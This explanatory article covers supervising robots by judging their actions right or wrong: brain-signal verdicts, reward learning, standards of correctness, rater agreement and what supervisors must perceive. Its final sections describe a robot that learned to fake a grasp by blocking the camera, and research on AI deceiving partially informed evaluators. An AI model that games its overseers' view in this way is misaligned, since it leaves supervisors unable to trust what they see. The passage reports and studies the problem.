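# Supervising a robot by judging its actions right or wrong

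## Controlling a robot, judging it, or leaving it alone

In supervision by evaluation, a person watches what an autonomous device does and judges its actions right or wrong, without commanding them. This lies between direct control, where the person supplies the movements or commands, and full autonomy, where the device acts without human judgement during operation. It is mainly of interest for people who cannot steer a machine well, such as a patient who cannot move, a remote operator with a slow connection, or a worker overseeing many vehicles.

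One task, done three ways, shows how controlling a robot differs from judging it or leaving it alone. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) built the set-up to teach a robot arm through its user's brain signals. The arm stands two metres from the user and points at a transparent panel between them. The panel has 13 positions, with neighbours 15 centimetres apart, and each move takes the arm one position left, right, up or down. One position is the target, and only the user knows which.

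Under direct control, the user picks every move. The arm needs no information about the target, but the user needs a way to send each decision, such as a joystick, a key, or a brain recording that a computer can translate into "left" or "up". Direct control is usually harder than choosing among four possible moves. An arm of this model has seven joints, and a user who controlled each one separately would have to supply seven numbers many times a second.

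In supervision by evaluation, the robot arm chooses each move and the user, called the supervisor, tells it whether the move was right or wrong. This judgement is called a verdict. For example, if the arm moves left when the target is on the right, the supervisor judges the move wrong. The supervisor never tells the arm where the target is or which move would have been better, so the arm has to find that out by trying.

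The user can also leave the arm alone. Without information about the target, the arm will wander over the panel and reach the right spot only by luck, so full autonomy makes sense here only if somebody has given it the goal beforehand. Other fully autonomous robots also depend on people, who write their programs and choose their training data but don't judge their actions while the robots are working.

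Engineers have long used a similar phrase, "supervisory control", for a broader role in which an operator watches a partly autonomous machine, gives it new instructions from time to time, and takes over when necessary. In supervision by evaluation, the person does not give instructions or take over.

### What a robot can do with a verdict

A verdict can change what the robot is doing now, or what it will tend to do later. *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposed both uses for a factory floor where workers wear headsets that record brain activity. If the robot reaches for a tool that the worker needs, the worker's brain response to the error can stop the robot at once. If the robot keeps making the same mistake, signs of the worker's irritation can help change its behaviour gradually.

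A policy is the rule by which a robot chooses an action in each situation. The arm's policy could be written as a list of 13 positions with a move beside each. A household robot's policy is far larger. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that takes in camera images and sensor readings and outputs either motor commands for single joints or larger steps, such as picking up an object. A reward is a number that scores an action. In the arm task, a verdict of right becomes a reward of +1 and a verdict of wrong becomes −1. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so that the robot collects more reward over time.

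A common version keeps a score for every move at every position. All scores start at zero, and the arm moves at random. If it moves left from the centre and receives a −1, the program lowers that move's score by a small step, to −0.1 if the step is a tenth, and from then on favours the other moves at that position. Later updates also add a fraction of the best score available at the next position, so a move's score can rise because of where the move leads as well as the verdict it receives.

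In most reinforcement learning, an engineer first writes a reward function, which is a formula that scores what the robot does. Metz and colleagues point out that for many real problems, finding a valid formula is as hard as solving the problem. In those cases, human judgement has to replace the formula, either as the reward itself or as evidence the robot uses to estimate what the person would reward.

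### Neighbouring kinds of guidance

Several other ways of guiding a robot resemble judging its actions right or wrong, and researchers classify them differently. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot hands that learn from people, separates corrective feedback, about how to do better, from evaluative feedback, about how well the robot did. It classes comparisons between two attempts as evaluative. For supervision by judgement alone, a finer division based on what the person supplies is useful.

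Someone who approves a plan beforehand also answers yes or no, but does so by predicting how the plan will turn out, whereas a verdict concerns something the robot has already done. In the factory system of Chakraborti and colleagues, a worker wears goggles that show symbols over the blocks the robot intends to use. The worker can claim one of these blocks, which makes the robot plan again with a different one. This prevents a conflict before anything has gone wrong.

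To stop the robot, a person presses a button and chooses only when to press it. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) model the press as a choice between whatever the robot was about to do and standing still from that moment on. A robot built on this model infers that its owner preferred it to stand still. The paper models a verdict of "wrong" (−1) as a judgment that the robot's action was worse than what the person had expected it to do. The verdict therefore implies that some other action would have been better, but doesn't specify which. The button also ends the movement, whereas a verdict may have no effect until the next time.

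A correction shows the robot a better movement for part of its path. For example, a person pushes the arm ten centimetres higher, and the program adjusts the rest of the path to fit. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) counts this among the more supervisory kinds of feedback, since the robot attempts the task by itself while the person watches and steps in. But the person has to know where the arm should go, at least for that stretch. The line between correcting and judging also depends on what the program records. Some methods in the 2025 survey record that a person intervened, discard the details of the intervention, and train the robot to make interventions less likely. These methods reduce a correction to a judgement of "wrong", which has the advantage that a clumsy push doesn't teach the robot a bad movement.

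In a demonstration, the person supplies the whole movement. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the robot stays passive throughout, whereas a correction refines only part of a motion the robot makes itself.

Comparing two attempts is the form of feedback closest to a verdict, because the person can answer just as briefly by saying which was better. Metz and colleagues call such feedback relative, and a judgement on a single action absolute. Suppose a robot knocks over a glass on both attempts, once gently and once hard enough to break it. A person who can only compare will pick the gentle attempt, which doesn't tell the robot that both were unacceptable. Verdicts alone would mark both as wrong but wouldn't show that one was worse. Researchers can convert some forms of feedback into others. *Learning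 from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), for instance, turns each correction into a comparison between the robot's behaviour before and after it.

### Two channels, and why one of them may be narrow

Two channels connect the person and the robot. The viewing channel shows the person the robot and its surroundings, either directly or through video and data. The return channel carries the person's verdicts or commands to the robot. In the arm task, the user looks through a clear panel, and 16 electrodes on the scalp pick up their response.

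Paralysis is one reason to limit a person's input to right-or-wrong judgments. A person who cannot hold a joystick may depend on a brain-machine interface, which turns recorded brain activity into commands. These interfaces usually try to decode the speed or position of an intended movement. Iturrate and colleagues object that users must then learn to shape their brain activity until it conveys everything the movement requires, which limits how complex the task can be. Recordings from the scalp are also noisy. A right-or-wrong judgment is easier to decode from them because the computer has only two cases to tell apart. People also produce a usable signal without trying. This signal, the error-related potential (ErrP), is a brain response that follows an action the observer takes to be wrong.

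Distance can also make judging a robot more practical than steering it. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator on Earth who steers a machine there is always reacting to an old picture, and each command may no longer fit the situation when it arrives. Engineers of remote manipulators met this problem decades ago. A judgment about an action is still true when it arrives late, and the robot can use it if it can match the judgment to that action, but by then it is too late to undo any damage.

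When one person supervises many robots, human time is scarce even if the connection is excellent. Ten robots that need continuous steering need ten people, which is partly why robotaxi companies use remote workers to advise cars that keep driving themselves.

Judging actions right or wrong reduces only the data that the supervisor sends to the robot. A remote supervisor may still need several video streams to give a one-bit, yes-or-no answer. Where the link is poor in both directions, as it can be under water, keeping the answer short helps little because the supervisor cannot see what the robot did.

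### Small messages, rare messages, rare attention

This kind of oversight can be limited in three separate ways: the messages may be small, the person may rarely send them, and the person may rarely pay attention. The terms "low-bandwidth" and "intermittent" don't distinguish all three.

The arm task has small messages but neither of the other properties. The arm makes a move every 2.5 to 4 seconds, so a session of 100 moves lasts about five and a half minutes and yields at most 100 bits, roughly what a dozen typed characters take up in a computer. The user must watch every move to supply those bits, and a user who looks away for ten seconds misses the chance to judge about three moves.

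A supervisor who speaks up only when something is wrong sends few messages if errors are rare. If the robot gets one move in fifty wrong, 100 moves call for two messages, but somebody still has to watch all 100 to catch the errors. Metz and colleagues note that a system can also read a lack of feedback as silent agreement, and *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* describes a method that treats the robot's situation as acceptable whenever the expert does not step in. Inferring approval from silence is reliable only if the supervisor is watching, because a supervisor who has left the room is silent too.

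A person's attention is rare only if they can turn to something else. They might look in at intervals, check a sample of actions, or wait until the robot asks. If they wait, the robot has to identify the moments a person should check, and it may choose badly. Messages can still be long when attention is rare, since a trainer might give one long demonstration and never come back.

A paralysed user with a single robot arm benefits from small messages and may be quite willing to watch the arm whenever it moves. Small messages alone will not be enough for a company that wants one worker to supervise thirty vehicles, because the worker cannot watch them all at once.

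### The case in four premises

One can set out the argument for supervision by evaluation as follows.

Premise 1: The person has a usable standard of right and wrong for what the robot does.

Premise 2: Judging the robot's actions demands less of the person than controlling them.

Premise 3: A verdict carries enough information to guide the machine.

Premise 4: The person's judgement stays reliable when attention is only occasional.

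Conclusion: A person with a narrow return channel and little time to spare can keep a robot doing what he or she wants.

A usable standard seems easy to find in the arm task, where a move is right if it brings the arm closer to the target. The standard is less obvious in a kitchen, where a robot that takes the long way round a carpet may be wasting time or may be keeping a wet mop off it. Metz and colleagues also warn that where the judgement is a matter of taste, people may be inconsistent, and there may be no true reward function for the robot to find.

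According to the 2025 survey, a teacher who judges a robot's actions needs to be able to evaluate its performance but needs no expertise in the task. This is plausible, since almost anyone can recognise a dropped cup, while few people could steer seven joints well enough to prevent the drop. But judging can still take time and effort even if it requires little skill, because watching a robot do a job can take as long as the job itself.

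But according to the same survey, evaluation gives only limited guidance towards the best policy, so the robot must explore more by itself, and a real robot that explores can break things. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared how far different kinds of feedback narrow the range of goals that fit a teacher's behaviour. In a small simulated world, five demonstrations narrowed it most and five emergency stops least, because a demonstration rules out many alternatives and a stop only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it more than demonstrations did, and stops still narrowed it least. They did not test plain verdicts, but in Jeon and colleagues' model a verdict also compares just one course of action with one other, which gives some reason to expect verdicts to narrow the range slowly.

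The premise about occasional attention raises an old concern about automation. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators have a great deal of responsibility but very little to do. Supervising reliable robots is such a job, and the supervisor has less to do as the robots become more reliable.

Not every use of the method needs all four premises. If a patient cannot control the arm at all, it doesn't matter whether judging is easier than controlling. A patient who watches every move doesn't need occasional attention to be enough. Both still need a standard to judge by and verdicts that give the robot enough information. The remote worker with thirty vehicles needs all four premises, especially the fourth, that occasional attention is enough, because a job that needs constant watching takes nearly as many people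 as driving would.

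## What makes a robot's action right or wrong

In the arm task, the supervisor only has to judge whether a move brings the arm closer to the target. In most other tasks, the supervisor could apply several standards, and the same movement can be right by one and wrong by another.

Suppose a robot arm carries a spoon across a kitchen table, passes two centimetres from a wine glass without touching anything, and puts the spoon on a plate. Whether that action was right depends on the standard used to judge it.

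| Standard | An action is right if | Verdict on the two-centimetre pass |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | it brings the task closer to completion | Right, since the spoon reaches the plate |
| Safety | the chance of harm is low enough | Wrong, if the arm's position can be off by three centimetres |
| Rule | it complies with a law or an instruction | Wrong, if the household's rule is to keep five centimetres from glass |
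| Manner | it suits the person's taste | Right for a daring user, wrong for a careful one |
| Best available | no other action would have been better | Wrong, if a wider path would have cost only half a second |
| Acceptable | it is good enough | Right, if the user only wants the spoon delivered and the glass intact |

Rules and safety can also conflict. A car that crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room breaks a traffic rule but lowers the chance of an injury. A company that wants right-or-wrong verdicts from its remote workers has to tell them whether rules or safety matter more.

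How a robot behaves around people involves more than the distance it keeps from them. In *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025), a study of robots moving among pedestrians, people rated a robot on how unobtrusive it was, how little it disturbed others, how smoothly it moved and how early it adjusted its path to avoid someone. The robot's errand matters too. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, point out that a robot has a better reason to rush past bystanders when it is carrying urgent medical equipment than when it is returning to recharge, even if the path is the same.

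In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues had six people watch simulated robots cross rooms and score each movement by two standards, from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (perfect). The first standard was disturbing nobody, and the second was moving efficiently towards the goal while disturbing nobody. A robot that stays in a corner would score well on the first and badly on the second.

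### The best action or a good enough one

Researchers disagree on whether "right" means best. In *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022), trainers give a positive answer only if they believe the action was the best. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the same kind of answer shows whether the last action was satisfactory.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) gives the usual definition of an action's value, Q(s, a), as the total reward expected if the robot takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose three paths past the glass have values of 10, 9 and 2, and the user will accept anything above 5. A supervisor who approves only the best action rejects the paths worth 9 and 2, while one who approves any acceptable action rejects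 only the path worth 2. The stricter supervisor must also know what the alternatives were.

The two standards differ most when every option is bad. Suppose a robot loses its grip on a bowl of soup and can only let it fall on the floor (−10) or into the user's lap (−100). If the supervisor accepts only good results, both actions are wrong, and the judgments don't teach the robot to prefer the floor. If the supervisor approves the best available action, dropping the bowl on the floor is right, but only once the robot has lost its grip. A robot that ignored this condition might learn that dropping bowls is right in general.

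People who test robots often settle for acceptable results. In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models control robot arms, observers accepted a wiped whiteboard when the writing seemed gone overall, even if faint marks remained. According to the paper, such results may vary slightly with the observer.

### An action, its outcome and the progress so far

A supervisor can judge what the robot did or how it turned out. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) describes a similar distinction in research on brain signals, between execution errors and outcome errors. In a computer game, a cursor that moves in a different direction from the joystick is an execution error, and a collision with a falling block is an outcome error. A person may also judge the situation the robot is in, which *FRESH*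 (2020) treats as a separate kind of feedback. For example, a robot that has just caught a tipping tray has done something good but is still in a bad situation.

Luck can make a good action end badly or a bad one end well. Suppose a robot hits a glass once in 100 attempts when it takes a wide path past it, and once in five when it takes a close path. The wide path is the right choice even if the glass breaks. A supervisor who judges by results will approve the close path four times out of five, despite the danger. A supervisor who judges the action itself can reject the close path every time, but must estimate the risk by eye.

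People's verdicts seem to depend on whether they know the result. *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues, 2021) reports a control experiment in which people watched a robot arm move past a wine glass. In one condition, they released a joystick as soon as they disliked a pass, and the arm swerved away. In the other, an operator kept the arm going whatever happened, and the participants gave their verdict afterwards. They rejected on average 64 of about 296 passes during the movement, but only 31 of about 303 afterwards, although the arm hit the glass more often when nobody stopped it. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because someone who sees the arm clear the glass easily learns that a collision was less likely than they feared. But a pass can be dangerous even if the arm misses the glass. The group was small, and its members differed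 widely in how many passes they rejected.

Knowing the result can also affect other judgements. *VABench* (2026), a test of robots' spatial skills, uses nine yes-or-no criteria to judge how a robot carried out a task and a program to check the final result. The paper raises the concern that annotators may simply infer their answers from whether the attempt succeeded.

A failed attempt can also contain right actions. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to steer an endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, through an opening. After a round in which 13 of 21 attempts failed, the software that revised the robot's policy picked out moments close to the failures. It kept the steering at those moments as an example to follow and set the forward motion to zero. Judging the whole attempt wrong would have counted against the steering too. The next version succeeded in 14 of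 21 attempts, up from eight, but the robot's instructions had also changed, which may account for some or all of the gain.

Judging progress means judging an attempt that is still under way. When a chore has separate parts, one can count how many are done. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes tests that measure the share of the goal's conditions a robot has met, so a robot that has put away two of three cups scores two-thirds. Progress is harder to judge in a continuous movement. For *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators watched videos and marked short stretches in which the robot visibly moved away from completing the task or lost its alignment with an object.

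### Detours, inaction and changes of mind

Judging progress by what is visible is unreliable when the path to the target is not straight. Suppose the target on the panel is two positions to the right of the arm, and a vase blocks the position in between. The arm can get there by moving up, right, right and down. Positions are 15 centimetres apart, so the first move increases the arm's distance from the target from 30 centimetres to about 33.5 centimetres.

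A supervisor who judges by straight-line distance will call that first move, up, wrong. They will also reject left and down, which take the arm further away too, and right, which hits the vase. Because the supervisor calls every move wrong, the arm cannot learn how to get round the vase. The supervisor would do better to count the safe moves the arm still needs to reach its goal. It needs four at the start and three after moving up, so moving up is right. Moving left is wrong because it leaves five.

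Counting the remaining moves assumes that the arm will continue sensibly. In Poole and Lee's definition, an action's value depends on what the policy does next. Moving up has a high value if the arm will then move right, but a low value if it will go straight back down. When the arm moves up, the supervisor sees the same thing in both cases.

An arm that moves every few seconds always gives the supervisor something to judge, but a household robot can also go wrong by doing nothing. If it stands still while a glass rolls towards the edge of the table, the supervisor needs some idea of what it should have done and by when, since a wait that is sensible for one second may be wrong after five. A designer can handle this by treating "wait" as an action and having the supervisor judge it at regular intervals. Stopping can also be the right action. An early design by Ng and colleagues had no way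 to stop the endoscope on contact, and people had to press the emergency stop in all 16 attempts.

A right action can become wrong if the user changes the goal midway, as when somebody asks for tea and then decides on water while the robot is reaching for the tea. In the arm task, a user who switches from a target on the left to one on the right will approve a move to the left and later reject the same move from the same position. These judgments don't show whether the user changed the target or made a mistake. Unless the user can announce a new goal, the earlier judgments will continue to favour the old one.

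### Wrong and unexpected

Whether an action surprises the person watching doesn't determine whether it is right or wrong. A robot might back away from a cup so that its gripper can approach from the side, which looks odd but is a good action. Another robot might bump the table every morning, which is wrong even though the person has come to expect it.

Reinforcement learning has a measure for whether an action is better or worse than expected, called the advantage. As Poole and Lee set it out, it is the action's value minus the value of the situation:

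A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the robot can expect from situation s if it follows its policy. If a clumsy robot usually spills, so that its V is −5, an action worth −2 has an advantage of +3, although it is still bad. For a skilled robot with a V of 9, an action worth 8 has an advantage of −1, although it is good. A supervisor who calls an action wrong whenever it falls short of expectation will approve the clumsy robot's action and reject the skilled robot's. In the model by Jeon and colleagues, "wrong" means worse than the person had expected, so the model allows for this.

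An inexperienced supervisor is likely to confuse unexpected actions with wrong ones because he or she has little to base expectations on except how people move. Robot joints can turn in ways that human wrists cannot, and a robot may take a strange path for a good reason. A newcomer who doesn't know the reason may call the movement wrong because it is unusual. With practice the strange movements become familiar, but so do the robot's regular mistakes, and an experienced supervisor may stop objecting to them. Brain recordings do not remove the problem. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, link the error-related potential to outcomes that differ from what a person expected, although they conclude that rarity alone does not explain the signal.

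### People who judged a robot arm by their own criteria

In most early experiments with error-related potentials, every participant applied the same objective standard, such as whether a cursor moved towards a marked target. *Inferring subjective preferences on robot trajectories using EEG signals* (2019) found that these potentials also appear when people judge by their own criteria. *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance* (Iwane, Billard and Millán, 2023) then examined how much those criteria differ between people.

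Seventeen healthy volunteers, on average 24 years old, sat facing a robot arm that moved from one side of a table to the other around a wine glass. The program randomly varied how wide a margin the arm left and how early it began to swerve. Participants started the arm with a joystick and released the joystick when a path seemed undesirable because the arm might hit the glass. The arm then rose and passed over the glass. After about 50 practice passes, each person judged about 400 more in a two-hour session. They rejected 27% on average. Eight participants had the arm hit the glass, about four times each.

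The researchers described each pass by how far the arm travelled and how close it came to the glass. Participants consistently rejected short passes that ran close to the glass and accepted long ones that kept well away. They disagreed mostly about the passes in between, which careful participants tended to reject and daring ones to accept.

Iwane and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on each participant's verdicts to see how much these criteria differed from person to person. The models predicted new verdicts by the same person with 92.2% accuracy and other people's verdicts with 89.7% accuracy, a small but statistically reliable difference. Approving every pass would have matched about 73% of the verdicts, so most of what a model learned about one person also held for the others.

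The experiment may understate how much people differ in ordinary life, because the participants were all young and healthy, watched the same glass and were told to look out for collisions. But some of the difference it found may not reflect their preferences, since two people who want the arm to leave the same margin can still disagree about whether it does.

The participants' standards were fairly steady. Batzianoulis and colleagues, who used the same set-up, found no trend in the rate of rejections over a session. If people had been rejecting passes merely because the passes were unfamiliar, the rate should have fallen, although earlier practice may have removed most of the surprise. In the same study, the robot used brain signals to adjust its path to each of eight users. They corrected 60 of 224 passes before it began adjusting and 9 of 336 while it was adjusting. The robot learned a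 path closer to the glass for one user than for another.

### How far supervisors agree

Supervisors agree most when somebody has defined success in advance. In *PROVE* (2026), annotators followed a fixed definition of completion and judged simulated robots mainly from images of the final scene. A second annotator gave the same verdict as the first on 95.4% of 1,000 attempts.

Percentages like this can overstate how well the judges agree. If two people each approve 90% of actions at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If these two people agreed on 91% of actions, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

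Judges with written criteria can also agree on how well a robot carried out a task. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded the quality of 908 successful attempts as high, medium or low, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85. For one task, their criteria allowed a robot to drop the object at most once for a medium grade.

Agreement is lower when the guidelines are looser. Bachiller and colleagues measured it for four of their raters with a version of kappa that counts small disagreements less than large ones. When each rater scored 200 movements twice for disturbance, kappa was 0.81 to 0.88 between a rater's two sets of scores and 0.56 to 0.85 between different raters. When the raters also had to consider efficiency, kappa fell to 0.71 to 0.76 for the same rater and was 0.57 to 0.74 between raters. Bachiller and colleagues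 suggest that people differ about how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently. Weighing two standards also seems to make a person less consistent.

Some raters are much worse than this. Of 34 people who answered all the control questions, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues found that eight contradicted themselves too often and six were too far from the group's average. Some people failed both tests, so 22 remained. Removing unusual raters makes sense for a general measure of good behaviour, but it would be a mistake for a robot that serves one person, because that person's verdicts may be consistent but different from everybody else's.

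Annotators also find it harder to agree on long videos and on how severe a failure is. *RoboGaze* (2026) had two people annotate each of 914 videos made by programs that predict how a robot's movements will look. Kappa was 0.74 for whether a video contained a failure, while agreement on severity, measured on a similar scale, was only 0.58. Kappa for spotting failures fell from 0.77 in videos of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 in those longer than 80 seconds. Short clips are therefore easier to agree on, but a short clip may show only the start of a detour, when the robot is moving away from its target.

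On this evidence, the first premise is most likely to hold for finished tasks with a clear definition of success. People's standards for how a robot should behave during a task are consistent enough to use, but somebody has to decide which standard applies and whose. A formula written in advance isn't necessarily better than people's judgment. For *PROVE*, annotators reviewed 8,677 attempts on which a simulator's built-in success test disagreed with the paper's automatic judge. Without seeing either result, they disagreed with the built-in test 95.4% of the time.

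### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Even a supervisor with a clear standard leaves out information by answering only "right" or "wrong". A user who rejects the two-centimetre pass doesn't tell the robot how bad it was or why. The arm may have been too close, moving too fast or carrying the wrong spoon. Approval leaves out information too. *Physical AI* warns that "success" can cover retries, excessive force and help from a person, and that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same as 90% at the first attempt.

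Repeated verdicts give the robot some information about how wrong an action is. If a user rejects nine in ten passes at a distance of two centimetres, five in ten at five centimetres and one in ten at ten centimetres, the robot can estimate the user's limit. Iwane and colleagues mapped each participant's limit this way from about 400 yes-or-no answers. But the method works only near the limit. A user will reject a scratched glass and a shattered glass every time, so the robot can't learn from repeated verdicts that shattering is worse.

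Repeated verdicts can reveal a person's reasons only if the designers have measured the features that matter to that person. Iwane and colleagues could relate verdicts to the arm's path length and its gap from the glass because they had chosen to measure both. If a participant had disliked the noise of the motors, the map would not have shown it. They acknowledge that other factors may have influenced the verdicts.

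A finer scale records how well the robot acted. For *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts gave each attempt a single score from 1 to 10 covering success, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. A score can carry about 3.3 bits, compared with one bit for a right-or-wrong verdict, but a 4 may still mean that the motion was jerky or that it was slow. Brain signals may also allow some grading. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an early experiment with two people in which a robot received −1 for a large error, −0.5 for a small one and +1 for no error. Kolkhorst, Burgard and Tangermann (2019), in *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals*, used such signals to rank a robot arm's paths by the user's preference.

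Detailed ratings are harder to give than simple right-or-wrong judgments. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) uses binary feedback rather than exact scores because exact scoring requires a person to understand the task well and rate the robot objectively. The weaker agreement on severity in *RoboGaze* supports this. Designers can make scoring easier. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the screen showed four earlier attempts with their scores, and users could revise those scores or skip an attempt they found hard to judge. A simulated robot learned to press a button from about 300 scores. *FRESH* adds "not sure" to the choice between good and bad, so supervisors don't have to guess when they are in doubt.

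To learn why an action was judged right or wrong, a designer can ask several yes-or-no questions, as *VABench* does with its nine criteria. Each answer then concerns one known standard, and people don't have to weigh smoothness against speed. But nine answers take longer than one, and a paralysed user who can respond only through an involuntary brain signal cannot work through a list of questions. In that case, the robot has to infer the reason from what the rejected actions had in common.

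## What the supervisor must see and know in order to judge

A supervisor with a clear standard can still give an incorrect verdict if they lack information. Suppose a robot arm in a warehouse lifts items out of bins and packs them into cardboard boxes. The supervisor sits in another building, watches through a camera above the packing table, and judges each action right or wrong. The next order is a blue mug, which belongs in box 7 with padding around it. The supervisor needs to know seven things, and a gap in any of them can make the verdict incorrect.

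| What the supervisor needs to know | How a verdict can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The goal | The customer has switched to a green mug, and the supervisor approves the blue one |
| The present situation | The mug has a crack on the side facing away from the camera |
| Which action the robot took | The gripper closed beside the mug, but from above it seems to hold it |
| What the action will lead to | The robot puts a heavy pan on top of the mug, which will break when the van brakes |
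| What else the robot could have done | The supervisor rejects a slow path without knowing that a shelf blocks the quick one |
| What the robot can and cannot do | The supervisor approves a loose grip, expecting the robot to tighten it, but the gripper has no touch sensor |
| How long the answer remains useful | The supervisor rejects the grip two seconds after the mug has fallen |

Some verdicts require less information than this. A supervisor who only checks whether the mug ended up unbroken in box 7 can ignore the robot's alternatives, but one who judges whether each movement was the best available needs nearly everything in the table.

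Knowing what a robot can do includes knowing how often it fails, and this knowledge can mislead a supervisor. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people watched an arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and pushed it when they expected a mistake. Each person watched 64 trials, in which a poor robot was set to fail 48 times and a good one 16 times. The paper reports that people missed 11.3% of the poor robot's failures and 2.8% of the good robot's, but these figures conflict with others it gives. Missing 11.3% of 48 failures would leave about five failures and 16 successes uncorrected, so failures would make up about a quarter of the uncorrected trials. The paper puts that share at 4.1%. The figures fit closely if the paper swapped the share of failures that people missed with the share of uncorrected trials that were failures. In that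 case, people missed 4.1% of the poor robot's failures and 7.1% of the good robot's, which would match the researchers' original expectation that people overlook more mistakes by a robot they trust.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Researchers who study how people operate machines call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley formally defined it in 1995, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises her definition as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and predicting what is likely to happen to them.

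A supervisor who sees the gripper, the mug and the number on the box has perceived the scene. Understanding it means realising that the gripper is holding the mug by its handle and that handles on this model of mug snap easily. Projection means expecting the mug to fall before it reaches the box.

The supervisor must first perceive the present situation and the robot's action, but cannot make sense of them without knowing the goal and the robot's abilities, which the camera picture does not show. The supervisor must also predict the action's consequences and how much time is left for a useful answer. Judging the alternatives is harder still, because it requires predicting events that never take place. A sharper camera therefore helps with only some of these tasks. For example, a new employee may see every detail of the robot's grip on a handle and still not know that the handle will snap.

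### Judging before or after the action is finished

A verdict on an unfinished action is partly a forecast. If the supervisor rejects a robot's grip on a mug while the robot is still carrying it, "wrong" means that the mug will probably fall. Once the mug has fallen and broken, the supervisor no longer has to forecast, but the verdict can only change what the robot does next time.

Even an immediate verdict can come too late for the robot to complete the task. For *Learning from Failure* (2026), two annotators examined 37 failed attempts by robots and noted the state each robot was in when the error began. In 29 attempts the robot could still have completed the task, but in the other eight the scene had already changed too much. The proportion will differ between tasks, since a robot can usually recover from dropping a sock but not from dropping an egg.

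People also tend to wait before correcting a robot. In the coloured-shapes study, those who corrected the arm let the good robot cover about 85% of its path on average, and the poor one about 95%, when the motion was efficient or designed to reveal its goal. The paper suggests that people gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt and held the good one to a higher standard. The task also encouraged waiting, because half of the planned failures would have put the shape down near the correct hole, and such a miss is hard to tell from a success until the arm has nearly arrived.

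A supervisor who answers earlier has a better chance of preventing harm, but people also reject more actions when they answer earlier, as they did in the wine-glass experiment. A designer can collect both an early answer and a later one, using the first to stop the arm and the second to train it.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Supervisors sometimes misread an action even after it is over. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. A program fitted a reward function to the answers, and the robots learned to maximize that reward. People typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips.

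OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was meant to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

If people prefer a false grasp to an obvious failure, training rewards the false grasp, so the robot didn't need to intend to deceive anyone. A hand can also get into position for a false grasp without learning to close its fingers properly. A supervisor's blind spot is therefore more serious than an occasional slip, because random slips tend to cancel out over many verdicts, while training keeps reinforcing any behaviour the supervisor consistently misjudges.

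A failure can look like a success in several ways, and blocking the camera is only one of them. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated judges of robots, describes four cases in which appearances don't reliably show whether the robot did the task. In the warehouse, the gripper might close on air and travel to the box as if it held the mug. It might deliver the mug to box 8 instead of the right box. The mug might go into the right box and then roll out again, or the arm might hide the box at the decisive moment.

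### Judging from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when a person sees only part of what a machine does and the training method assumes that they saw everything. In their model, the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares attempts by the value they expect under that belief:

perceived value = the sum, over everything that could have happened, of (the evaluator's belief that it happened × its true value)

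The machine is trained to raise this perceived value, which can differ from the true one.

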